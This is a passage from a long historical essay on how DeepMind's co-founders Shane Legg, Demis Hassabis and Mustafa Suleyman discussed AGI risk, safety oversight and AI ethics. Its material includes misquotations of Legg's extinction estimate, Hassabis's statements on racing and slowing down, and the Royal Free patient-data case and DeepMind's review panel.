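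The one-year limit, by contrast, lowers Legg's range by excluding some disasters. He expected that people would have to scale up a human-level system before it could threaten anybody. That might take longer than a year, and an extinction eighteen months after human-level AI would fall outside his range. The range also excludes a future in which humanity survived but permanently lost control of its affairs. His overall probability of disaster might have been lower or higher than the quoted range, and nobody can work it out from this answer.

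Kruel's wording is partly to blame. One version of LessWrong's page on the series called it "unreflective, poorly thought-out". Kruel replied on LessWrong Wiki's *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI* that he had twice asked the community to help refine the questions, and that they were "neutral and to the point". The questions were fairly neutral, but the one that depended on "badly done AI" should have defined the term.

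It would also be a mistake to take the midpoint of Legg's range, 27.5%, as his real view, because he was saying how little he knew and gave no hint of whether he leaned towards the top or the bottom. This hardly matters for deciding what to do, since even a one in twenty chance of everybody dying justifies much more work on preventing it. It does matter when people compare him with others. *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% to 20% over the next thirty years, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the chance of extremely bad effects at about 25%. Both estimates fall inside Legg's range, but this doesn't show that the three men agree, because each was estimating the chance of a different thing.

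### The quotation that lost its second half

Legg's answer became news when Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. About a week after the sale, *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*, published on NZEdge, a site that follows New Zealanders abroad, compared his prediction to that of a "ranting survivalist". It quoted him as expecting human extinction with technology playing a part, but left out the next sentence of the interview, which contrasted one year with a million.

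Business Insider later cut the quotation at the same place and added that Legg "thinks the team's advances could be what finishes off the human race". Legg had been answering a question about badly done AI in general, and hadn't mentioned DeepMind. A LessWrong post, *Google Has An Internal Committee To Discuss Its Fears About The Power*, then copied the passage, although the full interview was already on LessWrong.

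Legg's prediction isn't extreme over a span of a million years. A typical mammal species lasts about that long, and many people who have never worried about AI would agree that humans probably won't last forever. Journalists left out the time span, which made Legg seem to predict that everybody would die fairly soon.

The cut also removed the more alarming half of Legg's answer. He had put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at up to 50%, which is much worse than extinction at some unspecified date, and he had just sold his AI company to Google. A Business Insider profile of January 2017, reprinted as NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, restored his distinction between extinction within a year of human-level AI and extinction within a million years, but ended the quotation just before his estimate, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

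The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, knew Legg's views better than any other organisation and was calmer. In its February 2014 newsletter, MIRI discussed DeepMind's sale to Google and told supporters that Legg "takes AI risks quite seriously" and was far from the only person at DeepMind who cared about safety.

### Making safe what nobody yet understands

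Kruel also asked whether it was important to work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI. Legg saw "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He said researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, let alone how a human-level AI would work, so it was hard to see how anybody could make one safe. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying, but that without a concrete understanding of AGI any abstract analysis would be "very shaky".

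A reader objected in the comments that understanding AGI is different from trying to build it. The reader argued that researchers could study a space of possible designs, verify that it was safe, and only then explore it.

Legg's own thesis supports the objection, because its proofs about AIXI concern a machine that nobody can build. Legg also mentioned in the thesis that a doctoral student, Nick Hay, was looking into whether the theory could help with safety. The objection is also logically right, since engineers often reject unsafe designs on paper.

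But to verify that a whole space of designs is safe, researchers must know how the machines in it will behave, and the space must include the kind that people eventually build. A space chosen in 2011 probably wouldn't have included that kind, because researchers would have learned little about later language models from a proof about AIXI or a brain-like design.

Some of the most useful facts about these models only appeared once they existed, so nobody could have based a safety plan on them in 2011. In September 2026, DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan published an essay pointing out that the most advanced models write out part of their reasoning in a form people can read. They called this a rare chance to study how AI behaves, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay and on an interview Legg gave at the time.

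The same essay gives the objector something too. Shah and Dragan saw a worrying decline in the transparency of reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They thought companies could go on making more capable models if they built transparency in at the design stage. That is close to what the commenter proposed, which was to find a safer region of the design space and stay in it. (Shah and Dragan were criticising a competitor's product, which doesn't make them wrong.)

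Legg was largely right about how much anyone could learn in 2011. But he didn't really answer the question of whether people should try to build AGI before they knew how to make it safe. If they can't learn how until late in the process, they have to be willing to stop at that point. The first person to comment on Wood's report of the Halloween talk had already pointed out that if nobody can create Friendly AI until they understand AGI, Friendly AI may come too late.

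Legg had sketched a plan for this on his blog shortly before he started DeepMind. A parent organisation would fund several promising AGI teams and drop the ones that made no headway, while general ideas about safety developed in the background. When one team began to make serious progress, the focus would switch to making its design as safe as possible. This is a reasonable answer to the chicken and egg problem for a single organisation that can recognise serious progress. It works much less well if rivals won't wait, as they wouldn't in the arms race Legg described to Kruel.

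### What Legg has held since

At DeepMind, Legg took charge of the safety work himself. According to a profile reprinted by NZEdge, by January 2017 this work included a "big red button" for switching off a machine that had started behaving in unwanted ways. The research dealt with systems well short of AGI, so in practice he didn't wait for AGI before working on safety.

In May 2023 Legg signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many heads of AI companies signed it too, and by then the view was no longer eccentric. The statement gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it as honestly as someone who put it at 50%. His signature shows that he still took extinction seriously twelve years after the interview,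 but not whether his estimate had changed.

One widely used list of such estimates gives Legg's as "c. 5–50%", a figure taken from the 2011 interview. The list dates it May 2025, which is when someone looked it up.

His colleague Lila Ibrahim, now Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed the same statement but declined to give a number when Fortune (2026) interviewed her. She called such estimates "just guessing", though she was sure that the risk was "not zero". Legg had admitted much the same about his own estimate in 2011.

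In September 2026 Legg told the *Financial Times* that AI was improving very fast and that its capabilities must not get ahead of safety. He was speaking at the launch of the DeepMind Institute, which he leads with Hassabis and Google's James Manyika. The institute published Shah and Dragan's essay. Neither CNA's nor 凤凰网's report on the interview includes a new estimate of how likely extinction is.

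Legg did comment on a proposal related to his old fear of an arms race. Amodei had just suggested that companies slow the release of their most advanced models without stopping research altogether. According to CNA, Legg found this "interesting directionally" and "worth considering". 凤凰网 reported him adding that how to do it still needed serious discussion. This is mild language for someone who once put the risk as high as 50%, but Legg now helps run one of the laboratories that would have to slow down, whereas in 2011 he was free to give his own view.

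## How did Demis Hassabis speak about the danger in public?

Demis Hassabis spoke about the danger of AGI less often and much more calmly than Legg. From 2010 to 2021 he usually presented AGI as a scientific project that would help with disease and climate change, and described its risks as real but manageable. His best-known warning, against "moving fast and breaking things", came after that period. In private, according to Mallaby, he compared DeepMind to the Manhattan Project and imagined finishing work on superintelligence in what was effectively a bunker.

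| When | Occasion | What Hassabis said or did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | Singularity Summit | Described AGI as a research programme based on neuroscience |
| February 2015 | Atari results | AI worth worrying about was decades away |
| February 2016 | *Observer* profile, before the AlphaGo match | AGI would master cancer, climate change and finance |
| January 2017 | Asilomar conference | A race could lead developers to cut corners on safety |
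| December 2018 | *Times Magazine* interview | He would be more pessimistic about the world without AI |
| Late 2022 | TIME interview | Advised against moving fast and breaking things |
| May 2023 | One-sentence statement on extinction | Signed it |
| February 2025 | Paris AI summit | A race makes AI harder to keep safe |
| July 2026 | Published proposal | The US should set up a standards body, and laboratories might have to slow down together |
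| September 2026 | Reply to Dario Amodei | Amodei's call to slow down pointed in the right direction |

### From neuroscience to AlphaZero

Hassabis's talk at the 2010 Singularity Summit was sober by the standards of the event. Hodson reports that other talks had titles such as "AI against Aging" and "Replacing Our Bodies", while his was called "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI". Two days earlier he had told The Kurzweil Library that he thought the missing piece was an algorithm that could get from perceiving something to an abstract idea, such as what a city is. He gave a date for copying the brain's wiring, a method he rejected, but not for his own approach.

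When *Nature* published DeepMind's Atari results in February 2015, Hassabis told reporters that the risks deserved thought, but that any technology worth worrying about was decades away. The month before, he had signed an open letter calling for research on keeping AI beneficial.

In a talk that May, according to 33rd Square's *Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he described AGI as a process that turns "unstructured information into actionable knowledge". He planned to move on to 3D games, Go, simulations and eventually robots, and in the near term to YouTube recommendations and healthcare. His definition makes AGI sound like a tool for organizing information, and it leaves out goals and actions, which are what make a powerful machine dangerous. Legg's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals better describes DeepMind's own Atari program, which chose actions to raise its score.

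The *Observer* profile appeared three weeks before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. Hodson quotes its list of the subjects Hassabis said AGI would master, which also included energy, genomics and macroeconomics. The list added examples to the company's mission statement, which was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else.

Hassabis was more forthcoming about the danger in January 2017, at a conference in Asilomar, California, for AI researchers and people worried about their work. The programme from the organiser, the Future of Life Institute (2017), lists him as speaking on the morning of 7 January about how to create human-level AI. A panel that afternoon discussed what would happen if somebody succeeded. A partial transcript appears in the Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, compiled by a campaigner for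 such oversight.

Hassabis called coordination a core challenge. He wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish", in which developers neglect safety because it doesn't make their AI more capable and may even hold it back. He expected coordination to be hard once national governments were involved. He also believed people hadn't thought enough about how many AIs there should be, or who would set their goals. He suggested that the most capable developers agree on safety procedures, and perhaps on verifying their systems even if that took three years.

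The association also claims that the whole panel thought superintelligence might be only years or a decade away. That is its own summary, and the remarks it quotes from Hassabis include no forecast.

By December 2018 he was again reassuring the public. In *Probably the smartest brain in Britain*, a profile for the *Times Magazine*, Whipple (2018) wrote that Hassabis, like everyone in the field, had "a rehearsed answer" to the robot apocalypse. In Whipple's summary, AI raised ethical problems, but people could deal with them, and the problems it might solve outweighed those it might cause. Hassabis told him that the world was making almost no progress on problems such as Alzheimer's disease and climate change. He said it needed an exponential improvement in either human behaviour or technology, and he saw little sign of one in human behaviour.

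### How well his arguments hold up

Hassabis told reporters in 2015 that worrying AI was decades away, but his later forecasts suggest it was closer. By April 2025, according to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he was among the many researchers who thought AGI might arrive this decade, and he has since named 2028 or 2029. If he is right, AGI was about fourteen years away when he made the claim. Most experts at the time would have agreed with him, so his claim wasn't reckless. But Legg was giving even odds of AGI by 2028, so a reporter who called him instead would have heard a shorter timeline.

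A long wait before the danger arrives is also reassuring only if preparing for it takes less time. At Asilomar, Hassabis thought verifying the systems might take three years by itself, once developers had agreed to do it. Getting governments to agree could take much longer, so work might need to start immediately even if the danger were twenty years away.

Hassabis has also long described AI as a tool that can do good or harm depending on its use. In 2026 he still called it "the ultimate tool for science" in a conversation published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026) reports his usual point that the same models that might cure diseases or unlock fusion energy might also help somebody design a pathogen or launch a cyberattack.

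This is correct, and a good reason to keep the most capable models away from criminals. But it doesn't cover the danger Legg had written about, that a machine owned by someone well-meaning could pursue mistaken goals of its own. Hassabis clearly knew about that danger, because at Asilomar he asked who would set the AIs' goals, which ordinary tools don't have.

His faith in experiment is easier to defend, since researchers learn a lot about AI from experiments that they could not have learned from theory alone. Whipple noted that the people who build these programs often can't follow their workings, and Hassabis explained how he got around this with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that taught itself chess. Because he understood chess, he could watch the program move a knight six times to reach the right square and sense what the moves were meant to improve. He hoped this would help him understand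 programs working on problems he knew less well, such as proteins.

But the method depends on having an expert who can tell good behaviour from bad. AlphaZero was already much better than Hassabis at chess, and he could judge it only because chess has fixed rules and a clear result. There is no such check on a machine that is better than people at politics or biology. Experiments also have to be safe even if they fail, and an experiment on a superintelligence might not be.

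The argument that AI could help with disease and climate has the best evidence behind it. Two weeks before Whipple's profile appeared, DeepMind won a competition to predict how proteins fold. Hassabis told Whipple that AI might make a Nobel-level breakthrough. AlphaFold, the program that won the competition, later became accurate enough to be useful in designing medicines, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

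AlphaFold is not AGI, though. It only predicts protein structures, so its success shows that scientists can get some of the benefits Hassabis promised from AGI without building it. He would presumably answer that people had to find the protein problem and design a program for it, while the machine he described to Whipple would devise its own hypotheses and experiments in any field. That difference is real, and it is the reason to want AGI rather than more programs like AlphaFold. But he has to argue for AGI separately, and in interviews he tends to mix the case for it with the case for programs like AlphaFold.

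Hassabis told Whipple that he put his hopes in technology because people weren't improving their behaviour fast enough. The deeper problem with this is that making AGI safe also depends on their behaviour. In February 2025 he told Axios (2025) that rules for AI only work if most nations agree to them, and that this was getting harder. "Just look at climate", he said. Yet he had wanted AI partly because the world couldn't cooperate on problems like climate change.

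Finally, Hassabis relies on his own expertise. In 2023 he told Mallaby that he was a "cautious optimist" and that he trusted this judgment because he had lived with AI for decades. A person who thinks this way will naturally be impatient with alarm from physicists and rocket builders. But he was then complaining about people who saw no danger, including Yann LeCun, a fellow expert who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time and has a Turing Award. Experts know more about what the machines can do, but they disagree about the risk, and their training doesn't teach them how much of it everyone else should accept. Hassabis seems to have come to accept this. The Stanford Daily reports that in May 2026 he called the public "right to be concerned".

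### When he warned against moving fast

Hassabis said he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things" in a TIME interview published in January 2023, *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*. "Move fast and break things" is an old Facebook motto that encouraged engineers to release a technology first and fix its problems later.

The conversation probably took place a little earlier. In April 2025 the interviewer, Billy Perrigo, placed it two and a half years back, before the rest of the world "went AI-crazy", which would be about October or November 2022. But the January article sets the interview in the uncertain climate after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT went viral that December. "Two and a half years" is a round figure, so Hassabis may have spoken shortly before or after ChatGPT's release.

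In either case he gave the warning after 2021, so it is not an example of DeepMind's early caution. No earlier public version has been found, although one of his other 2022 interviews may contain one.

The date matters because Hassabis's warning to Perrigo was sharper than what he told Whipple in 2018. He said some people in the field were like experimentalists who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". That comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that experiment will keep AI safe, because it implies that some experimenters are a source of the danger.

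The warning also matters because of what Hassabis did next. Within months of ChatGPT's release he told Mallaby, in a remark quoted in the LessWrong *Book review*, "This is wartime". Google merged its two laboratories and put him in charge of catching up. He may have meant the warning and still decided that somebody careful had to win. But advice to go slowly deserves less weight when it comes from a company that speeds up whenever a rival does.

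### The bunker

The bunker is the secluded research centre where, according to Mallaby, Hassabis imagined finishing a safe superintelligence. In the passage quoted in *Book review*, Mallaby compares it to the wartime bomb laboratory and to the secret space station in the novel *Ender's Game*, where the military trains a gifted boy to save humanity. The reviewer adds that Hassabis identifies strongly with the boy. The idea of the bunker "bubbled up in conversation periodically", but nothing suggests that anyone drew up plans for a building.

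If the last steps to superintelligence are the dangerous ones, a team needs time to check each of them. A project without rivals has that time, and if it works in seclusion, it also has no customers or investors asking for a product.

For this to work, the team has to recognise the last steps when it reaches them, and its owner has to let it stop earning money. The best people also have to be willing to join one project under one leader, and the founding of OpenAI in 2015 showed that they weren't. The bomb project is also a strange model for avoiding a race. Its scientists started because they feared Germany would build a bomb first, they continued after Germany was no longer a competitor, and Soviet spies stole the design.

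Hassabis made the same comparison to Mallaby, who recalled at the Council on Foreign Relations that he had asked him about DeepMind's first office in London. Hassabis replied that it was perfect, because the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction at a pedestrian crossing just outside, and "we are the new Manhattan Project".

Mallaby also told a story about Elon Musk, who had met Hassabis through their shared investor, Peter Thiel. Musk said his rockets were the most important project in the world, since people could go to Mars if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered that if his AI wanted to follow them, it would build its own rocket. After a long silence, Musk said he thought he wanted to do AI too.

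If Mallaby's account is right, Hassabis could vividly describe an AI with dangerous aims of its own before the sale to Google, one that would decide to chase people to another planet and so was not a neutral tool. In the years around the sale, he talked to reporters about AGI being decades away and the diseases AI could help cure. But Mallaby did his interviews from about 2022 onwards, when a nuclear comparison made a founder sound serious rather than cranky, and the story may have become more dramatic in retelling.

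### Scientific restraint or message management

Part of the difference between the two tones is normal for a careful scientist. In 2015 DeepMind's best program played Atari games, and no experiment could have shown that its successors would endanger anyone. AI researchers had embarrassed themselves before by promising too much. A researcher might reasonably speculate among friends but keep to the evidence with a reporter. Hassabis also spoke on camera at Asilomar about a dangerous race, which suggests he wasn't hiding his opinion.

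By contrast, Hodson wrote in 2019 that DeepMind believed it had to proceed carefully "to avoid scaring the public with the prospect of AGI". Some of its researchers complained that they needed layers of internal approval before submitting work to a journal or conference. Hodson also thought that good publicity gave Hassabis leverage over Google, because it made DeepMind valuable to its owner while it was losing hundreds of millions of pounds. Frightening headlines would have reduced that leverage.

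A later remark fits this reading too. In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (January 2026), Albergotti asked Hassabis about growing public hostility to AI. Hassabis said that one way to combat it was to use AI for breakthroughs in health care, materials and energy. He surely wants those breakthroughs for their own sake, but he also knows they improve AI's reputation.

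I think message management explains more of the record than restraint does, mainly because a scientist keeping to the evidence would have said that nobody knew whether people could control a superintelligence. Hassabis said roughly that to Mallaby in 2023, when he said that the honest position was not knowing how dangerous AI was. In 2018, Whipple heard a much more confident answer, that the problems were solvable and the benefits larger.

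Hassabis was not necessarily being cynical in keeping quiet. Someone who believes the safest path is a single project without rivals has a good reason to do so, because warning people about a powerful technology also draws interest to it. Musk, for example, heard about the danger in private, tried to buy DeepMind, failed, and helped start its first serious competitor. This was close to the arms race Legg had feared in 2011.

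Hassabis's silence didn't prevent the race, and it left less time to prepare. In January 2026 he told Albergotti that there was a lot to think through and not much time left before AGI. Governments might have started thinking it through in 2015 if Hassabis, as head of the leading laboratory, had told them what he was telling his friends.

### From the pause letter to Amodei's essay

Hassabis refused to sign the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. He told Mallaby that only the signatories would have stopped, that nobody would have checked, and that a pause had to include China. He also thought a long pause could make things worse, because chips would keep improving and, by the time it ended, a teenager at home might have the computing power of a whole data centre. "Random actors" would then have replaced the few leading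 developers, who at least knew one another.

His point about chips is a good argument against a ten-year ban on training that leaves chipmaking alone. It is much less persuasive against the six-month pause the letter proposed, because chips don't improve very much in six months. His question about who would do the checking was harder to answer.

Two months later he did sign the same statement on extinction as Legg. He told Mallaby that he would have liked it to include a sentence about the benefits of AI, but signed because he thought credible people had to oppose the idea that there was no risk. He gave no probability for the risk, saying only that it wasn't zero.

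Since then his public statements have moved closer to what he said at Asilomar. At the Paris summit in February 2025 he warned that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep safe. Eleven months later, when shortages of memory chips were holding the industry back, he told Albergotti that slower progress "may be a good thing". Google was planning to build data centres on an unprecedented scale at the time, so his own employer had not chosen the slowdown.

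In July 2026, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body and that developers share each new model with it 30 days before launch, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. If this uncovered major risks, the leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown. He called for "urgent action" in the "precious window before AGI arrives", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*.

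The proposal partly addresses his own objections to the pause letter, since an official body would do the checking and any slowdown would follow from its findings. It doesn't deal with China, which he had thought essential in 2023. The 30 days are also much shorter than the three years of verification he had suggested in 2017. A month might be enough to find out whether a model will help somebody make a weapon, but it is probably too short to establish whether a very capable model is hiding something. A check just before launch also comes after the company has built the model and perhaps used it internally for months.

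On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Hassabis replied the same day, according to NDTV's *"Governments Should Listen": Rishi Sunak Backs Calls To Slow Advanced AI Race* (2026). He wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that he had recently proposed a standards body because the details needed working through. Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* describes him as by then chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, though NDTV still called him chief executive.

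Hassabis's post was more supportive than Legg's comment that the idea was worth considering, and very different from his own fierce objection to a pause in 2023. But it didn't commit Google DeepMind to any of the three steps in Amodei's plan. Anthropic immediately committed to the first, which was to give outside evaluators permanent access to its systems on the same terms as employees. Hassabis had some excuse for not committing to the later steps, since competition authorities might not let companies agree among themselves to slow down, according to Hindustan Times, but this didn't prevent him from giving evaluators access to his own laboratory.

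## What did Mustafa Suleyman mean by AI ethics?

When Mustafa Suleyman talked about AI ethics, he mostly meant the conduct of the people who build and own AI. He asked who gains from it, whom it harms, what happens to private information, and who can hold a technology company to account. In June 2015 he told a London audience that existential risk had become a distraction from these questions. Yet he was reportedly the keenest of DeepMind's leaders on having a board to oversee AGI.

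Suleyman's approach faced its hardest test in DeepMind's work with British hospitals. DeepMind promised never to link patients' data to Google and set up a panel of outsiders to review that work. In November 2018 it announced that Google would take the work over, and the panel closed.

### Washing machines and tractors

Suleyman made the 2015 remark on 5 June at Machine Intelligence 2015, an event that the investment firm Playfair Capital organised at Bloomberg in London. Another speaker at the event was from a centre for existential risk, according to Seldon's *Machine Intelligence 2015 hosted by Playfair Capital at Bloomberg* (2015).

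Mizroch (2015) reported the talk for the *Wall Street Journal* in *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*. Suleyman said existential risk had "become a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues" and had "completely overshadowed the debate". He described AI as "a hugely powerful tool that we control and that we direct", and said its makers would limit what it could do, as the makers of washing machines and tractors do. Business Insider's *Google* adds that he spent several minutes showing slides of impending natural disasters, which he thought people should worry about instead.

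The report made Suleyman sound more dismissive than he was. Mizroch wrote that Google's researchers found it "preposterous" to talk about AI destroying everyone, but in the quotation Suleyman used that word for spending time on consciousness and robot rights. He complained that existential risk crowded out other subjects, but he didn't say that the risk was zero.

Earlier that year, the three founders had taken a milder position together in *General Purpose Learning Machines* (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015). They wrote that everyone should think very seriously about the safety and ethics of AI, but that human-level AI was not around the corner. They said it would take "a generation of talented researchers", which would leave time to work on the safety questions. Legg co-wrote this while giving even odds of human-level AI by 2028, which was only thirteen years away, less than a typical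 generation.

Suleyman's own timeline was longer, or at least vaguer. In October 2016 he thought AI was still decades away from replacing people at work on a large scale, according to Fortune (2016). Android Authority reported that at another talk in London that December, he said general AI was so far out that "we can't really measure it". His ranking of the problems depended on this timeline. Biased software and misused data were clearly more urgent if AGI was forty years away, but if Legg was right, the danger from AGI might arrive within a few election cycles and needed attention as well.

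### Who builds it and who pays for it

Suleyman set out his proposals in three essays between November 2017 and September 2018. The first appeared in the *Financial Times*, and 杨 (2017) reprinted it with a Chinese translation in *DeepMind 联合创始人 Mustafa 谈 AI 能否带来平等*. Suleyman described three "asymmetries" between the technology industry and everyone else.

The first asymmetry he described was in the workforce. Silicon Valley salaries were twice the median wage in the rest of the United States, and women and minorities were badly under-represented among the people who designed products for everybody. The second was in knowledge, because outsiders couldn't see how complex algorithms worked or how they affected people. He cited the MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini, whose exhibits showed how often facial recognition failed on darker skin. The third was in incentives. Investors measured a company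 by its valuation and its number of active users, so founders had little reason to think about social harm or listen to critics.

In the second essay, *DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman* (2018), he complained that engineers replaced hard judgments of value with numbers they could track. He wrote that counting likes is far simpler than understanding what being liked does to a person's confidence. He wanted new ways of making decisions that included the public directly. He spoke on the same theme that month at the Royal Society of Arts in London, in a talk titled *Has technology lost society's trust?* (2018).

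The third essay, *AI offers a unique opportunity for social progress* (2018), is the most hopeful. Suleyman thought AI could relieve shortages of doctors and cut energy use, and cited DeepMind's results as evidence, including savings of around 30% on cooling Google's data centres. But he named facial recognition in drones and biased predictive policing as threats to people's rights, and proposed rewriting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to include digital rights.

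At a Bloomberg conference in Paris, Suleyman told Silicon Valley to stop "tossing half-baked things over the fence", according to the Daily Herald's *Silicon Valley must consider tech ethics, DeepMind co-founder says*. He said companies should work out how people might misuse a product before releasing it. He was still head of DeepMind's applied division, so he said this before going on leave in August 2019, and at least three years before Hassabis's better-known warning about moving fast.

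This programme had much to recommend it, because the harms Suleyman listed were already happening, so researchers could measure them and companies could fix them. But it was vague about power. He called for new incentives, new organisations and more accountability, but seldom said who should be able to overrule a company that preferred to carry on.

At the 2015 event, somebody asked Suleyman why Google was keeping the membership of DeepMind's ethics board secret. "That's what I said to Larry", he answered, meaning Google's co-founder Larry Page, and added, "Fundamentally we remain a corporation". He wouldn't describe the board's members, powers or procedures. A year later he gave a public lecture in Oxford on the ethical stewardship of AI, which the organisers said they would not film "due to content subject", according to Oxford Neuroscience's *Bellwether Lecture* (2016).

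### Wanting a safety board anyway

An AGI safety board fits Suleyman's view of AI ethics if the main danger is the technology's owner. The founders were selling a very ambitious AGI project to Google, one of the largest companies in the world, and a board could stop Google from misusing what they built. Suleyman had the same worry about predictive policing, though more was at stake with AGI. Somebody could want such a board without believing that an AGI would act against the people who made it.

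He also had a tactical reason to keep superintelligence out of his speeches. In a 2023 interview with Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said the obsession with superintelligence had harmed the debate, because policymakers found it speculative and stopped listening. People who had barely heard of AGI knew the paperclip story, a thought experiment in which a machine built to make paperclips destroys humanity to make more. He gave this explanation eight years after the London talk, but it fits what he said there about the Terminator dominating the conversation.

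Neither reason explains Suleyman's comparison of AI to tractors. If people could be confident of controlling AI and limiting its abilities as they do with farm machinery, AGI would need only ordinary product regulation, not a special board. Either Suleyman had that confidence and wanted the board only as a check on Google, or he had doubts and told the audience something more reassuring. The public record doesn't show which.

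Suleyman's public reassurances also worked against him. A secret ethics board has only as much power as its company allows, unless outsiders press for it to do its job. By telling the press that existential risk was a distraction, he gave outsiders a reason to lose interest in the body he most wanted Google to take seriously.

### A partnership and a research unit

In September 2016 DeepMind joined Google, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft in founding the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that would study the effects of AI and publish advice on good practice. Suleyman and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft were its first co-chairs. Its board had equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate seats. Charities and campaign groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, soon joined the Partnership. Suleyman wrote in 2018 that it would let technologists and activists take part "on an equal footing".

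They took part in discussions as equals. The Partnership could recommend that its members do something, but it could not make them do it. In 2020 the digital rights group Access Now resigned, saying it had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes. The Partnership continued after Suleyman left Google.

DeepMind Ethics & Society was an internal research unit run by Sean Legassick, a technology consultant, and Verity Harding, who had led public policy for Google in Europe. They announced it on 3 October 2017 in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, where they wrote that "technology is not value neutral". Suleyman repeated that line almost word for word in the *Financial Times* the next month. The unit started with eight people and expected to have about 25 within a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics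 unit* (2017).

TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017) lists the unit's five principles. Technology should serve the social and environmental good, research should be rigorous and based on evidence, the unit should be open about its work and funding, it should include diverse voices, and the public should have a say. The outside fellows who advised the unit included James Manyika, now one of the leaders of the DeepMind Institute, and Nick Bostrom. Bostrom is the Oxford philosopher best known for writing about existential risk and superintelligence, so Suleyman's ethics did include that subject.

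The staff planned to start publishing research in 2018, IBTimes UK reported. The unit's job was to study and advise, and nothing in its stated principles gave it a veto over DeepMind's projects. DeepMind went on employing ethicists, but the unit's name fell out of use without any prominent announcement that it had closed.

### The Royal Free

DeepMind's work in hospitals began in July 2015 with the Royal Free, a National Health Service (NHS) trust in London. Doctors there wanted a faster way to spot acute kidney injury, which has few early symptoms and can kill. The usual sign is a rise in blood levels of creatinine, a waste product. DeepMind built an app called Streams that ran blood results through a standard NHS formula and sent an alert to a doctor's phone. The project was the hardest test of DeepMind's AI ethics, although Streams did not use machine learning or any other AI.

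To test the app, the Royal Free gave DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients. It transferred them in October and November 2015, four months after Suleyman had urged his audience to concentrate on practical ethics. Acute kidney injury affects 13–18% of people admitted to hospital, so most of these patients would never have needed the alert. The Royal Free's contract was with Google UK Limited, not DeepMind.

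The public learned the scale of this in April 2016 from Hodson's report in *New Scientist*. DeepMind and the hospital replaced the contract that November. On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, concluded that the original arrangement had broken data protection law, according to Digital Health News' *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*. The regulator thought patients wouldn't reasonably have expected the hospital to use their records this way, and that the hospital hadn't told them enough.

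The finding was against the Royal Free hospital, which was the "controller" of the data. Under British law, the controller decides what to do with data and carries most of the legal responsibility, while a "processor" handles it on the controller's instructions. A solicitor who examined the case for DeepMind's outside reviewers agreed that the company had been only a processor, and found no evidence that it had broken its contract or breached confidence.

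That clears DeepMind of a legal charge, but Suleyman had always said that acting ethically meant doing more than the law required. If DeepMind wanted the public involved in decisions, it could have asked whether patients knew about the transfer before accepting 1.6 million of their records. In July 2017, Suleyman and his colleague Dominic King, a surgeon who helped run DeepMind Health, admitted that they had concentrated on what doctors wanted and thought too little about patients.

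### The reviewers

DeepMind had announced the Independent Review Panel in February 2016, before the scandal broke. It had nine members.

Julian Huppert, a former Member of Parliament, was the chair. The other members included Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, and Mike Bracken, who had run the British government's digital service. Suleyman wrote that he hadn't known any of them beforehand and had wanted people who would "yell at us".

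The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described the unusually generous terms of its work in its first report. The reviewers signed no secrecy agreement and could talk to the press whenever they liked. They set their own agenda, and their only duty was to publish a report each year. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and any experts they chose to hire. Hetan Shah, head of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies handling sensitive data should follow DeepMind's example.

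DeepMind Health's independent reviewers hired a solicitor and a security firm, which found eleven weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, ten minor and one moderate. They also criticised the first Royal Free contract as unclear. Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, thanked them for their honesty. But the reviewers could not stop a project, block a contract or remove a manager.

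Hodson reports, citing several people familiar with the matter, that Bracken resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. Bracken had asked Suleyman to give the reviewers the powers of non-executive directors, the outsiders who sit on a company's board and vote, and Suleyman reportedly scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Bracken is on the panel's July 2017 membership list but not the June 2018 one, which is consistent with the reported date.

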